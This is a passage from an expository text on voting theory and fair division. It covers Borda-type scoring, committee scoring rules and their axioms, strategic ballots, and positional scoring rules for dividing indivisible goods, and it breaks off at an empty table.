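The objection from irrelevant alternatives is that the presence of z, which cannot win, determines whether x or y wins. Maskin answers that z is not a spoiler in the usual sense, because nobody ranks it first and so it splits no one's vote, and that its position in voters' rankings is evidence of how strongly they prefer x or y. This answer works if z is on the ballot for reasons unrelated to the contest. But suppose that only x and y were standing, with y ahead 55–45, and that x's supporters then nominated z, a slightly worse copy of x. Every voter ranks z directly below x, which produces the rankings in Maskin's first election, and x wins. The 45 voters now rank an alternative between x and y, although their preference for x is no stronger than before. Maskin's assumption that the alternatives are interchangeable in advance is reasonable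 when a society adopts a rule before it knows what it will vote on, but much weaker once people can choose the alternatives with the rule in mind.

Voters can do the same thing with their ballots. If the second election shows everyone's true preferences, y should win. The 45 voters can prevent this by pretending to prefer z to y, which reproduces the first election and elects x. The 55 can retaliate by ranking y, z, x. Then y wins with 110 points and z comes second with 100, ahead of x with 90, even though every voter's true ranking puts z last. We therefore cannot tell from the points whether a gap on a ballot reflects a strong preference or a strategic vote.

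The usual reply is that the problem is general. Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that every non-dictatorial rule that picks a single winner from three or more possible winners sometimes rewards a false ranking. Maskin adds that asking voters for their utilities would make things worse, because they would have a reason to exaggerate even with two alternatives. With three alternatives, Borda removes the incentive to lie if voters can hold only the three rankings of a Condorcet cycle (such as xyz, yzx and zxy), but this is essentially the only such case.

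Eliminating alternatives in rounds may reduce manipulation somewhat. Goto and Nakada cite findings that, with three alternatives, Baldwin's and Nanson's rules are less open to manipulation than scoring rules, and that finding a successful manipulation is NP-hard. But NP-hardness offers little protection in a small election where a voter can guess how the others will vote.

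## Axioms for electing committees by scores

A voter's ballot shows which of two results she prefers when one seat is at stake, but it may not when there are several. A voter who ranks a, b, c, d in that order does better with {a, b} than with {c, d}, but her ballot doesn't show whether she prefers {a, d} or {b, c}. A scoring rule for committees has to compare such committees anyway. k-Borda and Chamberlin–Courant both use Borda's points, but they compare {a, d} and {b, c} differently.

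### Scoring a list of places

Elkind, Faliszewski and colleagues (2015), in *Properties of Multiwinner Voting Rules*, introduced committee scoring rules, a class that covers most of the usual rules. When m candidates compete for k seats, a committee's members hold positions i₁ < i₂ < … < iₖ on each voter's ballot, listed from best to worst. A committee scoring function f assigns a number to every such list. The only restriction is that a better list never scores less, so if iₜ ≤ jₜ for every t, then f(i₁, …, iₖ) ≥ f(j₁, …, jₖ). A committee's score is the sum of f over all ballots, and the committee with the highest score wins.

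Besides k-Borda and Chamberlin–Courant, the class contains two simple rules used in some public elections. The single non-transferable vote (SNTV), which Puerto Rico uses in parliamentary elections, elects the k candidates with the most first places. Bloc voting, common in local elections, gives one point to each of a voter's top k candidates. With four candidates and two seats, the four rules score the six possible lists as follows.

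| Places of the two members | k-Borda | Chamberlin–Courant | SNTV | Bloc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st and 2nd | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 1st and 3rd | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 1st and 4th | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 2nd and 3rd | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2nd and 4th | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3rd and 4th | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The restriction leaves only one comparison open, between "1st and 4th" and "2nd and 3rd". k-Borda and Bloc score these two lists equally, while Chamberlin–Courant and SNTV favour the list with the voter's first choice. A rule that counted only the member each voter ranks lowest would favour "2nd and 3rd". Adding a constant to a column, or multiplying it by a positive number, does not change who wins. *Committee Scoring Rules* (Faliszewski, Slinko and colleagues, 2018) proves that two scoring functions define the same rule only if they are related in this way, so the four columns represent four different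 rules.

Monroe's rule has no such column, because its capacity limit makes a voter's points depend on the other ballots too. It must therefore be treated separately, and it fails several axioms that every committee scoring rule satisfies.

### Extending Young's theorem

Skowron and colleagues treat a committee rule as a way of ranking all committees of a given size. They prove that such a rule is a committee scoring rule exactly when it satisfies anonymity, neutrality, consistency, continuity and committee dominance. The first four are the axioms of Smith and Young, applied to committees instead of single alternatives. Committee dominance requires committee X to rank at least as high as committee Y whenever every voter can pair the members of X with the members of Y so that she likes each member of X at least as much as that member's partner. With one seat, it reduces to the Pareto-type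 condition that stops lower places from earning more points than higher ones.

Consistency, which here applies to each pair of committees separately, is the most demanding of the five. Monroe's rule violates it in an example by Elkind and colleagues with five candidates and two seats. In the first group, three voters rank a, c, d, e, b and one ranks b, e, c, d, a. In the second group, two voters rank a, b, c, d, e, one ranks c, d, b, e, a, and one ranks b, c, d, e, a. The Monroe scores are:

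| Committee | First group | Second group | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a, c} | **13** | **15** | 28 |
| {a, b} | 12 | 14 | **29** |

Both groups elect {a, c}, but together they elect {a, b}. In the first group, a has three supporters but can represent only two, so under {a, b} the third is represented by b, her last choice. After the merger, a can represent four voters, including all three of these supporters. The supporter of a who is now assigned to b comes from the second group and ranks b second. This reassignment adds 3 points to the score of {a, b} and none to the score of {a, c}.

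Skowron and colleagues argue that rejecting consistency is hard to justify because it means treating large and small societies differently. The example weakens this argument somewhat. Monroe's rule changes its result because the merged group can assign its representatives more efficiently, which seems a good reason to anyone who wants equal constituencies.

The proof of the theorem could not simply copy Young's, because pairs of committees lack a symmetry that pairs of candidates have. In a single-winner election, renaming the candidates can turn any pair of candidates into any other pair, so a neutral rule must treat all pairs alike. But no renaming can turn the committees {a, b} and {a, c}, which share a member, into {a, b} and {c, d}, which do not.

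Skowron and colleagues start with rules that compare two committees at a time and may produce cycles, as majority voting can. They show that any such rule satisfying anonymity, neutrality, consistency and continuity must assign points to pairs of position sets. A voter who ranks the members of committee C₁ in positions I and those of C₂ in positions J adds d(I, J) to the comparison, where d(J, I) = −d(I, J), and the sign of the total decides which committee is preferred. To find d, they choose one kind of ballot that favours C₁ as a unit of weight and ask how many copies it takes to balance other ballots. If three of these balance two ballots of a kind that favours C₂, each of those two is worth 3/2 points to C₂. Continuity guarantees that every ballot has a finite weight.

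The next step requires the comparisons to form a ranking without cycles. When two committees differ in only one member, comparing them is much like comparing two candidates, and a geometric argument in the style of Young's yields a score f for each list of places, with d(I, J) = f(I) − f(J). Induction through an intermediate committee then shows that the same scores work for committees that differ in more members. For example, {a, b} and {c, d} have no member in common, but each shares one with {a, c}.

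Anyone who accepts the theorem's axioms has a reason to add up scores, but the axioms don't determine which scores to use. Rules as different as k-Borda and Chamberlin–Courant satisfy all five, so choosing between them requires further criteria.

### Debord's axioms for k-Borda

Debord's *An axiomatic characterization of Borda's k-choice function* (1992) shows that k-Borda is the only committee rule that satisfies neutrality, faithfulness, consistency and cancellation. The same four properties single out the Borda count when there is one winner. For committees, faithfulness means that if there is only one voter, the committee consists of her top k candidates. Cancellation means that if every pair of candidates ties head to head, all committees tie. When Skowron and colleagues wrote, they knew of no other theorem that singled out one committee rule without first restricting itself to a narrower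 class of rules.

A two-voter election shows how cancellation rules out Chamberlin–Courant. One voter ranks the candidates a, b, c, d, the other ranks them d, c, b, a, and there are two seats. Every pair of candidates ties 1–1, so cancellation requires all six possible committees to tie. They do under k-Borda, where each candidate has 3 Borda points and each committee has 6. But Chamberlin–Courant gives {a, d} 6 points, because both voters get their first choice, and {b, c} only 4. Cancellation therefore requires a rule to treat a committee with both voters' favourites the same as one with neither.

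Chamberlin–Courant also violates faithfulness. With one voter, every committee that includes her first choice gets the top score, so the remaining seats are filled arbitrarily. Debord's theorem is therefore a good argument for k-Borda if the aim is to find the candidates with the broadest support, but a weak one if voters need a representative of their own.

### Weighting the second-best member

Faliszewski and colleagues place k-Borda and Chamberlin–Courant in separate subclasses. A *separable* rule, such as k-Borda, adds up points for individual candidates:

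f(i₁, …, iₖ) = γ(i₁) + γ(i₂) + … + γ(iₖ),

where γ is an ordinary positional scoring function. It elects the k candidates with the highest totals. Bloc is only *weakly* separable, because its γ changes with the number of seats: a second place is worth nothing when there is one seat and a full point when there are two. A *representation-focused* rule, such as Chamberlin–Courant, uses only the best member, so f(i₁, …, iₖ) = γ(i₁). SNTV belongs to both subclasses, since no more than one member can hold a voter's first place, and it is the only rule that does, apart from degenerate ones that declare every committee a winner.

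Faliszewski and colleagues illustrate the differences with a shop that has room for k T-shirt designs and wants to sell as many shirts as possible. If customers buy only their favorite of all the designs on the market, the shop should use SNTV. If they buy every displayed design that is among their top k, it should use Bloc. If they buy just one such design, it should use a version of Chamberlin–Courant with k-approval in place of Borda points. The right committee scoring function depends on how much an extra good option is worth to someone who already has one, and a ranking does not contain that information.

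A larger class expresses that value directly through weights λ₁, …, λₖ on a voter's best, second-best and later members:

f(i₁, …, iₖ) = λ₁γ(i₁) + λ₂γ(i₂) + … + λₖγ(iₖ).

These are called ordered weighted average (OWA) rules, although the weights need not add up to 1.

| Rule | Points γ | Weights λ₁, λ₂, …, λₖ |
|---|---|---|
| k-Borda | Borda | 1, 1, …, 1 |
| Chamberlin–Courant | Borda | 1, 0, …, 0 |
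| Harmonic Borda | Borda | 1, 1/2, …, 1/k |
| Bloc | k-approval | 1, 1, …, 1 |
| Proportional approval voting | t-approval | 1, 1/2, …, 1/k |

Harmonic Borda generalises to weights 1/t^q for the t-th best member, where q ≥ 0. Setting q = 0 gives k-Borda, and as q grows the rule approaches Chamberlin–Courant. In the six-voter election, with five ballots a, b, c, d and one ballot d, c, b, a, suppose the second-best member has weight x. Then {a, b} scores 16 + 10x, {a, c} scores 17 + 5x, and {a, d} scores 18, so all three tie at x = 1/5. A larger x elects {a, b}, the majority's two favourites, while a smaller x elects {a, d}, which includes the lone dissenter's first choice. Harmonic Borda with q = 1 has x = 1/2 and elects {a, b}.

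Thorvald Thiele proposed the weights 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on for approval ballots in the nineteenth century. If a party has s seats and v supporters who approve only its candidates, another seat adds v/(s + 1) points, the same quotient that the D'Hondt method uses to allocate parliamentary seats. With Borda points, the gain also depends on how each voter ranks the candidate, so harmonic Borda lacks this link to proportional representation. According to *Allocation Proportionality of OWA--Based Committee Scoring Rules*, no committee scoring rule can always match each party's share of seats to its share of points.

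Some plausible preferences do not fit the OWA formula. A customer might buy two shirts if both are among the best 1% on the market, and otherwise one shirt if it is among the best 10%. The second shirt must then meet a stricter standard than the first, so each position in the sorted list needs its own scoring function. Faliszewski and colleagues call this wider class of rules *decomposable*.

### Shortlists, films and parliaments

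The appropriate subclass depends on what the committee is for. Elkind and colleagues consider three tasks: shortlisting applicants for a university post, choosing a few films for a long flight, and electing a parliament. The literature often calls the corresponding aims excellence, diversity and proportionality. A shortlist should normally include both or neither of two very similar candidates, while an airline gains little from showing two nearly identical films. A parliament resembles the airline's selection, except that each member should also represent about the same number of people.

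Excellence leads to separable rules through an axiom called non-crossing monotonicity. Under this axiom, a winning committee must still win if one of its members moves up one place on a ballot without passing another member. For example, if all the applicants on a shortlist deserve their places and one improves without hurting the others, they should all still deserve them.

Faliszewski and colleagues prove that the only committee scoring rules with this property are the weakly separable ones. In an election with one voter for each of the m! possible rankings, all committees tie by symmetry. If one voter then moves a candidate up one place, every committee that contains her but not the candidate she passes must still win, so all these committees must gain the same number of points. The gain therefore depends on the candidate's place and not on the other members' places. Adding up these gains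 from the bottom of the ballot gives separate points for each member.

Chamberlin–Courant fails the test because a committee does not always gain when one of its members moves up a ballot. If c moves up on the ballot of a voter whom a represents, the score of {a, c} stays the same. The rival committee {b, c} may gain a point, if c represents that voter there, and overtake {a, c}. This would be odd for a shortlist, but it makes sense when the aim is to give everybody one good option.

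### Adding a seat

Committee monotonicity requires that when the number of seats grows, the members of the smaller committee keep their places. If there are ties, every winning committee of one size must extend to a winning committee of the next size, and every larger winning committee must contain a winning committee of the smaller size. Elkind and colleagues prove that a rule has this property exactly when it ranks the candidates in some way and elects the top k. Among committee scoring rules, the separable ones have this property, and no others do. They include k-Borda and SNTV.

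Four ballots are enough to show that Chamberlin–Courant and Monroe fail:

| Voter | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | c | b | d |
| 2 | b | c | a | d |
| 3 | a | c | d | b |
| 4 | b | c | d | a |

With one seat, Chamberlin–Courant, Monroe and k-Borda all elect c, which has 8 Borda points to 7 each for a and b. With two seats, Chamberlin–Courant and Monroe drop c and elect {a, b}, which gives all four voters their first choice. k-Borda keeps c and adds either a or b.

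Dropping c would be absurd for a shortlist, because nobody should lose an interview when the department decides to hold one more, but it is reasonable when the goal is representation. Elkind and colleagues credit the reason to the political economist Duncan Black. If voters range from left to right, a centrist is the natural choice for one seat, but a moderate from each side represents them better when there are two. Keeping the centrist would leave one side without a member of its own.

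Bloc can also drop a winner when a seat is added, which is harder to defend because Bloc does not try to give each voter a representative. Suppose four voters rank the candidates a, b, c; b, c, a; a, c, b; and c, b, a. With one seat, only first places count, and a wins with two points. With two seats, first and second places count equally, so b and c win with three points each, while a still has two.

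Committee monotonicity also conflicts with majority rule. A weak Condorcet committee is one in which no member loses to an outsider by a majority. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) proves that no family of rules can satisfy committee monotonicity and also elect a weak Condorcet committee whenever one exists. Suppose x beats y, y beats z, z beats x, and w ties with all three. With one seat, w must win because every other candidate is beaten by someone. With three seats, {x, y, z} must win because w beats none of them, while any committee that includes w leaves out a member of the cycle who beats one of the two included. Committee monotonicity is violated because w is elected when there is one seat but not when there are three.

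### Rising support and large groups

Candidate monotonicity is weaker than non-crossing monotonicity. It requires only that if a winning candidate moves up on someone's ballot, she still belongs to some winning committee, though its other members may differ. Every committee scoring rule satisfies this, because the move cannot lower the score of a committee that includes her or raise the score of one that doesn't.

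Under Monroe's rule, a committee member can lose its seat when a voter ranks it higher. In one example, six voters fill two seats, and their ballots are a, c, d, b; c, a, d, b; b, d, c, a; d, b, a, c; d, a, c, b; and b, c, d, a. The committees {a, b} and {c, d} tie for first with 15 points each. If the fourth voter then moves a above b, {a, b} falls to 14 points and {c, d} wins alone. Candidate a already represents three other voters, the maximum allowed, so b must still represent the fourth voter, who now ranks b lower.

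*A Unified Framework of Multi-Stage Multi-Winner Voting* (2024) treats candidate monotonicity and consistency as matters of fairness to candidates, and candidate monotonicity as essential when the candidates are people. On this view, the failure of Monroe's rule is more troubling in a parliamentary election, for which Monroe designed it, than in a choice of films.

The solid coalitions axiom, which concerns proportionality, requires that any candidate ranked first by at least n/k of the n voters be elected. In the four-voter election above, half the voters rank a first and the other half rank b first, so with two seats both must win, but k-Borda leaves one of them out. SNTV always satisfies the axiom, because k other candidates with at least as many first places would require more than n ballots.

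Chamberlin–Courant and Monroe fail too, although they are designed for representation. In a counterexample by Elkind and colleagues, nine voters fill three seats from seven candidates. Candidate d has three first places, while a, b and c have two each. Both rules elect {a, b, c}, which scores 51 of the 54 possible points because one of d's supporters ranks a second, another ranks b second and the third ranks c second. Replacing a, b or c with d would gain 3 points by giving d's supporters their first choice, but lose 4 by moving two other voters from their first choice to their third.

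Elkind and colleagues regard solid coalitions as desirable for a parliament but not crucial, while they consider a weaker condition, the consensus committee property, fundamental. It requires that if k candidates share all the first places equally, up to rounding, those k must win. Chamberlin–Courant and Monroe satisfy it. The distinction seems sound because d's supporters in the nine-voter election all get their second choice, whereas a consensus committee gives every voter their first choice. But how bad it is to exclude d depends on Borda's assumption that the step from first to second place is no larger than any other.

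The results for the main rules, including a test of unanimity, are:

| Rule | Committee monotonicity | Candidate monotonicity | Consistency | Solid coalitions | Consensus committee | If all voters share the same top k, only they win |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNTV | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Bloc | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| k-Borda | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Chamberlin–Courant | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
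| Monroe | no | no | no | no | yes | yes |

The number of axioms a rule satisfies is a poor measure of its quality. SNTV satisfies the most, yet it ignores everything below first place. If all voters rank the candidates a, b, c, d, it gives b, c and d equal claims to the second seat, although every voter prefers b. Chamberlin–Courant has the same defect, because a committee containing a already gives every voter their first choice. This makes both rules unsuitable for shortlisting. It matters less when choosing films for a flight, since each passenger watches only their favourite of those offered.

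### Partial ballots and strategic voting

All these results assume complete and honest ballots. *Strategic Voting Axioms for Multiwinner Elections*, by Lieberman and Jones, drops both assumptions and scores partial ballots in two ways. If a voter ranks l of the m candidates, the pessimistic version gives each unranked candidate 0 points, and the optimistic version gives each of them m − l − 1, the score for the next free place. With five candidates, a ballot listing only a and b gives them 4 and 3 points. Each of the other three gets 0 under the pessimistic version and 2 under the optimistic one.

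Lieberman and Jones define six axioms. Two require that adding names to the end of a ballot neither harm nor help a candidate already on it. Two more require the same of reordering the names below a candidate. The fifth, "no skipped payment", requires a voter who contributes to a lower choice to contribute also to every elected candidate she ranks higher. The sixth, "favourite betrayal", requires that a voter never gain by swapping her favourite with another candidate.

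The way partial ballots are scored determines which kind of dishonest ballot can help a voter. Pessimistic k-Borda can reward leaving a candidate off. In one example with five candidates and two seats, a voter honestly lists a, b, c, and b and c win with 13 and 12 points, ahead of a with 11. If she leaves c off her ballot, c drops to 10 and her favourite, a, wins a seat instead. Optimistic k-Borda can reward padding a ballot to bury a rival. In one example, a voter honestly lists only a and b, and b and e win with 12 and 11 points, ahead of a with 10. Listing a, b, c, d, e instead lowers e to 9, and a wins a seat.

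For comparison, Lieberman and Jones include the single transferable vote (STV), which elects candidates who reach a quota, transfers their surplus votes, and eliminates the weakest candidates in turn.

| Rule | Can adding names hurt a candidate listed higher? | Can adding names help a candidate listed higher? |
|---|---|---|
| k-Borda and Chamberlin–Courant, pessimistic | yes | no |
| k-Borda and Chamberlin–Courant, optimistic | no | yes |
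| Monroe, either version | yes | yes |
| STV | no | no |

STV also passes both reordering axioms, because a ballot moves on to a lower choice only after the rule has elected or eliminated the higher ones. All the Borda-based rules fail them, even Chamberlin–Courant, which scores a committee only by each voter's best representative in it. A voter's lower choices represent her in committees that lack her favourites, so she can reduce those committees' scores by moving their members down.

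Monroe's rule fails all six axioms. In one example, four voters rank the candidates a, b, c, d; a, d, c, b; a, c, d, b; and c, b, d, a. With two seats, {a, c} beats {a, b} by 11 points to 10. The first voter would prefer {a, b}, which contains her top two candidates. In that committee b represents her, because a can represent only two of the three voters who rank it first. If she moves b to first place, {a, b} wins by 11 points to 10. Monroe's rule therefore violates favourite betrayal, as does every other rule that Lieberman and Jones examine. Chamberlin–Courant does satisfy no skipped payment, because a voter's representative is always the member she likes best.

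Each failure shows only that some election rewards the tactic. Such elections may be rare, and voters may not know enough about the other ballots to use the tactic safely. Lieberman and Jones leave the frequencies to future work, but they suggest how the setting should affect the choice of scoring method. They favour optimistic scoring when critics who know all the nominees draw up a shortlist for an award, because the priority there is that a long, honest ballot does not hurt a critic's favourites. In a public election with many unfamiliar names, honest voters will often stop early, so pessimistic scoring is safer because it gives no points to candidates a voter has left out.

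## Axioms for dividing goods by scores

A member of parliament can represent thousands of voters, but when heirs divide furniture, each piece goes to one person, who may receive several. Suppose that n agents divide m goods that cannot be split or shared, and that each agent ranks the individual goods. A simple measure of an agent's satisfaction is the sum of the scores of the goods it receives. Adding scores assumes that the goods are neither complements nor substitutes, so an agent cannot report that a dining table is worth little to it without the chairs. Rankings of whole bundles would contain this information, but with ten goods each agent would have to rank more than a thousand bundles.

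### From Borda scores to allocation rules

Brams, Edelman and Fishburn (2001), in *Paradoxes of Fair Division*, used Borda scores to compare divisions in which agents receive different numbers of goods. They assumed that every good has some value to everyone, so they gave an agent's last choice 1 point instead of 0, and its first choice m points. A "Borda maxsum" division has the highest total score, and a "Borda maximin" division has the highest score for the worst-off agent.

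Maximizing the total Borda score and maximizing the lowest score (Borda maximin) can lead to different divisions, even with only three goods. Suppose agent 1 ranks them a, b, c and agent 2 ranks them a, c, b. Giving a and b to agent 1 and c to agent 2 yields 5 and 2 points, for a total of 7, the highest possible. Giving a to one agent and b and c to the other yields 3 points each, for a total of 6. Brams and colleagues thought that Borda maximin generally gives the fairer division when the two conflict.

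They also found that the Borda maximin rule can conflict with envy-freeness, which requires that no agent prefer another's bundle to its own. In one example with three agents and nine goods, an envy-free division gives the agents 20, 22 and 24 points. The Borda maximin division gives them 21, 21 and 24, but one agent then holds its first, second and sixth choices while another holds that agent's third, fourth and fifth. Whether the first agent envies the other depends on its utilities, which the ranking does not show. Brams and King (2005), in *Efficient Fair Division*, found by computer that Borda maximin divisions lead to envy only rarely, while divisions that make the worst-ranked good anyone receives as highly ranked as possible do so quite often.

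Baumeister, Bouveret and colleagues (2017), in *Positional Scoring-Based Allocation of Indivisible Goods*, extended these criteria to a family of scoring allocation rules. Each rule combines a scoring vector with a way of comparing the agents' totals:

- The sum rule maximises the total over all agents.
- The minimum rule maximises the score of the worst-off agent.
- The leximin rule does the same, then breaks ties by the second worst-off agent, then the third, and so on.

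Leximin corrects a weakness of the minimum rule, which treats scores of 2, 5, 4 and 6 as no better than 2, 3, 2 and 4. *Fair Division of Indivisible Items* (Brams, Edelman and Fishburn, 2003) had already used leximin with Borda scores, under the name "equimax".

The scoring vector can be Borda (here from m points down to 1), t-approval, lexicographic (where scores double with each step up the ranking) or quasi-indifference, which makes all goods worth almost the same. With four goods, quasi-indifference scores might be 1.04, 1.03, 1.02 and 1.01. A larger bundle then always scores higher than a smaller one, and the ranks matter only when comparing bundles of the same size. This suits cases in which everyone should get about the same number of goods.

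The sum rule gives each good to an agent who ranks it highest, while the minimum and leximin rules are usually much harder to compute. The sum rule can leave someone with nothing. Suppose the first agent ranks four goods in the order c, b, a, d, the second ranks them c, a, b, d, and the third ranks them b, d, c, a. With Borda scores, the highest total is 14, and one allocation that reaches it gives a and c to the second agent, b and d to the third, and nothing to the first. The minimum rule gives c to the first agent, a and d to the second, and b to the third, so that each has 4 points.

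The choice of scoring vector can matter just as much. *Sequential Allocation Rules are Separable* (Kuckuck and Rothe, 2018) describes two allocations of nine goods to three agents. All three agents do better in one allocation under Borda scores and in the other under lexicographic scores. For example, one agent receives its second, eighth and ninth choices in one allocation and its third and fifth in the other. These bundles score 11 and 12 under Borda but 131 and 80 under the lexicographic vector.

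### Where the scale starts

In an election, the winner is the same whether last place is worth 0 points or 1. When agents divide goods, the result can change. Suppose two agents both rank a, b, c:

| Split | Scores 3, 2, 1 | Scores 2, 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| {a} and {b, c} | 3 and 3 | 2 and 1 |
| {b} and {a, c} | 2 and 4 | 1 and 2 |
| {c} and {a, b} | 1 and 5 | 0 and 3 |

With scores of 3, 2 and 1, the minimum rule selects the split {a} and {b, c}. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, that split ties with {b} and {a, c}, because the worst-off agent has 1 point in both splits. Leximin cannot break the tie, since the other agent has 2 points in both.

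Adding a constant t to every score gives an agent t extra points for each good it holds, so agents with more goods gain more. The sum rule still selects the same allocations, because all m goods must be assigned and every allocation's total rises by mt. If some goods could be left unassigned, the totals could rise by different amounts. The minimum and leximin rules also select the same allocations when every agent must receive the same number of goods.

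A large enough shift turns Borda into quasi-indifference. Adding 100 to the Borda scores 4, 3, 2 and 1 and then dividing by 100 gives 1.04, 1.03, 1.02 and 1.01.

In committee selection, setting the last-place score to 0 was a convention that made approximation ratios comparable. In the division of goods, it is an assumption about value, because an agent may receive nothing, and a score of 0 treats its last choice as worth no more than that. Giving the last choice 1 point is also an assumption about value. With three goods, the Borda scores become 3, 2 and 1, so the second and third choices together are worth exactly as much as the first. A ranking supports neither assumption. Baumeister and colleagues accept that their scores may be far from the agents' actual utilities so that they need to ask only for rankings.

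### Separability and a refuted conjecture

Suppose a rule has divided some goods, and a few agents then leave with their shares. If the remaining agents apply the rule again to the goods they hold, a separable rule returns the same division. Baumeister and colleagues show that the sum, minimum and leximin rules all fail this test whenever the scores fall strictly from each place to the next. Their counterexample has nine goods:

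| Agent | Ranking | Bundle under the sum rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, d, c, f, h, g, b, e, i | a, d |
| 2 | b, e, a, h, g, c, d, f, i | b, e, g, h |
| 3 | c, f, a, b, i, d, e, g, h | c, f, i |

The sum rule first gives h to agent 2, who ranks it fourth, rather than to agent 1, who ranks it fifth. When agent 3 leaves with c, f and i, h becomes agent 1's third choice, because two of those goods ranked above it, but h remains agent 2's fourth choice. The sum rule therefore moves h to agent 1, and g for the same reason, although neither agent's order of the remaining goods has changed. The minimum and leximin rules start with {a, d, h}, {b, e, g} and {c, f, i}, and make agents 1 and 2 exchange h and g after agent 3 leaves.

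Agent 1's claim to h is weak at first only because agent 1 prefers c and f, neither of which it receives. Borda elections violate independence of irrelevant alternatives in much the same way.

Baumeister and colleagues conjectured that no scoring allocation rule is separable, "perhaps under mild conditions" on the scores and the way of comparing totals. Kuckuck and Rothe refuted this. Some counterexamples are trivial, including two rules that almost entirely ignore the rankings. The first maximises the score of the best-off agent, so it gives everything to one person, and it does so again in any smaller group that includes that person. The second is the minimum rule when every good is worth 1 point. It only has to make the bundles as equal in size as possible, and the bundles of any smaller group are then also as equal as possible.

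The main counterexample is a sensible procedure in which agents take turns picking their favourite remaining good. It is separable if, when some agents leave with their goods, the others keep their order of picking. Those who stay then pick the same goods as before, because they didn't get any of the missing goods the first time either.

Kuckuck and Rothe use lexicographic scores to show that turn-taking is a scoring allocation rule. Under these scores, an agent's total identifies exactly how it ranks the goods it receives. With five goods, the scores are 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, so an agent with a total of 11 must have its second, fourth and fifth choices (8 + 2 + 1). Kuckuck and Rothe then compare allocations by the good due at the first pick, then the second, and so on. Turn-taking produces the allocation that ranks best in this comparison.

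The conjecture is therefore false as stated, but the refutation uses scores as a code rather than as amounts of satisfaction. Kuckuck and Rothe left open whether separability fails for all strictly decreasing scores under the usual family of ways to compare totals, which includes the sum and the product and approaches leximin at one extreme. They report that a computer search usually finds a counterexample for any particular member of the family. They also proved that separability fails for approval scores under the sum and under leximin.

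### Ranking a good higher, and adding goods

The scoring rules do better on monotonicity, which requires that an agent who receives a good still receive it after moving it up in their ranking. All three rules satisfy this for every scoring vector, provided they break ties by a fixed order of allocations. Moving the good up cannot lower the score of any allocation that gives it to this agent, and it cannot raise the score of any other allocation, because the goods the agent gets there keep their places or fall.

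The agent may still lose something else. Suppose agent 1 ranks four goods a, b, c, d and agent 2 ranks them d, a, b, c. The sum rule gives a, b and c to agent 1. If agent 1 moves b and c above a, it keeps both, but a becomes its third choice and goes to agent 2, who ranks it second. An agent whose honest ranking is b, c, a, d can therefore get all three by claiming to rank a first. Moving a good up can also change the rest of an agent's bundle under the minimum and leximin rules.

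Object monotonicity requires that nobody be worse off when there are more goods to divide. Rankings often don't determine which of two bundles an agent prefers, so Baumeister and colleagues use a lenient version, which a rule violates only if some agent is worse off under every preference over bundles that fits its ranking. The sum rule satisfies this version with two agents, under suitable tie-breaking, but fails it with three. Suppose agents 1 and 3 rank five goods a, b, c, d, e and agent 2 ranks them b, c, d, e, a. Agent 2 gets b, c, d and e. Two new goods, f and g, are then added. Agent 1 ranks them last, agent 3 ranks them first, and agent 2 ranks them just above e. Agent 3 gets both. Good e drops to sixth place for agent 2 and goes to agent 1, who ranks it fifth, so agent 2 loses e and gains nothing in return.

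The minimum and leximin rules fail even with two agents. If agent 1 ranks five goods a, b, c, d, e and agent 2 ranks them d, e, a, c, b, leximin with Borda scores gives {a, b, c} to agent 1 and {d, e} to agent 2, for 12 and 9 points. If a sixth good, f, arrives, and agent 1 ranks it just below c while agent 2 ranks it last, leximin moves c to agent 2 and gives f to agent 1, so that each has 14 points. Agent 1 is worse off because it likes f less than c. An egalitarian can defend this, since the new good allows the rule to help the agent who had less. The sum rule's failure, in which agent 2 loses e because of two goods it does not receive, is harder to defend.

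Another test adds a second agent with the same ranking as an existing one. Under the sum rule with suitable tie-breaking, the two agents must split exactly what the original agent had alone. The rule still formally passes, because the pair together is no worse off than the single agent was.

### Proportional Borda allocations

Proportionality requires that each of the n agents receive at least 1/n of its total value for all the goods. In *Proportional Borda allocations*, Darmann and Klamler study when this is possible if agents value the m goods by Borda scores, from m − 1 down to 0, and all receive the same number of goods. It can be impossible when each agent gets only one good. For example, if two agents share two goods and prefer the same one, one of them gets 0 points.

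If each agent gets an even number of goods, a proportional allocation always exists. The agents can reach one by picking goods in the order 1, 2, …, n, then in reverse, and repeating. The hardest case is when all rankings are identical, because the agents then compete for the same goods. In that case, with two agents and four goods, agent 1 gets its first and fourth choices and agent 2 gets its second and third, so each receives 3 of the 6 points.

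A proportional division is also guaranteed to exist when the number of agents is odd and each gets an odd number of goods greater than one. For three agents and nine goods, letting the agents pick in the order 1, 2, 3, 3, 1, 2, 2, 3, 1 guarantees each agent 12 of its 36 points. When the number of agents is even and each gets an odd number of goods, an equal share of the points is not a whole number, so proportionality is impossible if all agents rank the goods identically. Darmann and Klamler show that each agent can still get within half a point of an equal share.

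If two agents' rankings differ at all, a proportional allocation exists for every even number of goods except six. With six goods, no such allocation exists in four cases: when the rankings are identical, or when they differ only in the order of the second and third goods, of the fourth and fifth, or of both pairs. Each agent needs 8 points. The agent without the top good can reach 8 only by taking the second and third goods and one of the next two, which leaves the other agent with at most 5 + 2 + 0 = 7.

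These guarantees depend on Borda's equal steps. With lexicographic scores, two agents who share a first choice cannot both get half of the total value, because that good is worth more than all the others together. The zero point matters again if bundles may differ in size. Suppose three agents all rank six goods in the order a, b, c, d, e, f, with scores from 5 down to 0. The bundles {a}, {b, e} and {c, d, f} are then worth 5 points each, a third of the total. If every good is worth 1 point more, the bundles are worth 6, 7 and 8 points, and the agent who gets {a} falls below its fair share of 7.

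### Dividing a budget

Unlike furniture, money can be split in any proportion, and everyone can benefit from what it pays for. In *Portioning Using Ordinal Preferences*, Airiau, Aziz and colleagues use positional scores to divide a budget among projects. A voter's satisfaction is the average score of the projects, weighted by each project's share of the budget. Airiau and colleagues compare the sum and leximin rules with the Nash product, which multiplies the voters' satisfactions.

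In their example, a family divides the time on a car journey among five kinds of music. Three children rank them a, b, c, d, e, the mother e, b, c, d, a, and the father c, a, e, d, b. With Borda scores from 4 to 0, the results are:

| Rule | Division | Each child | Mother | Father |
|---|---|---|---|---|
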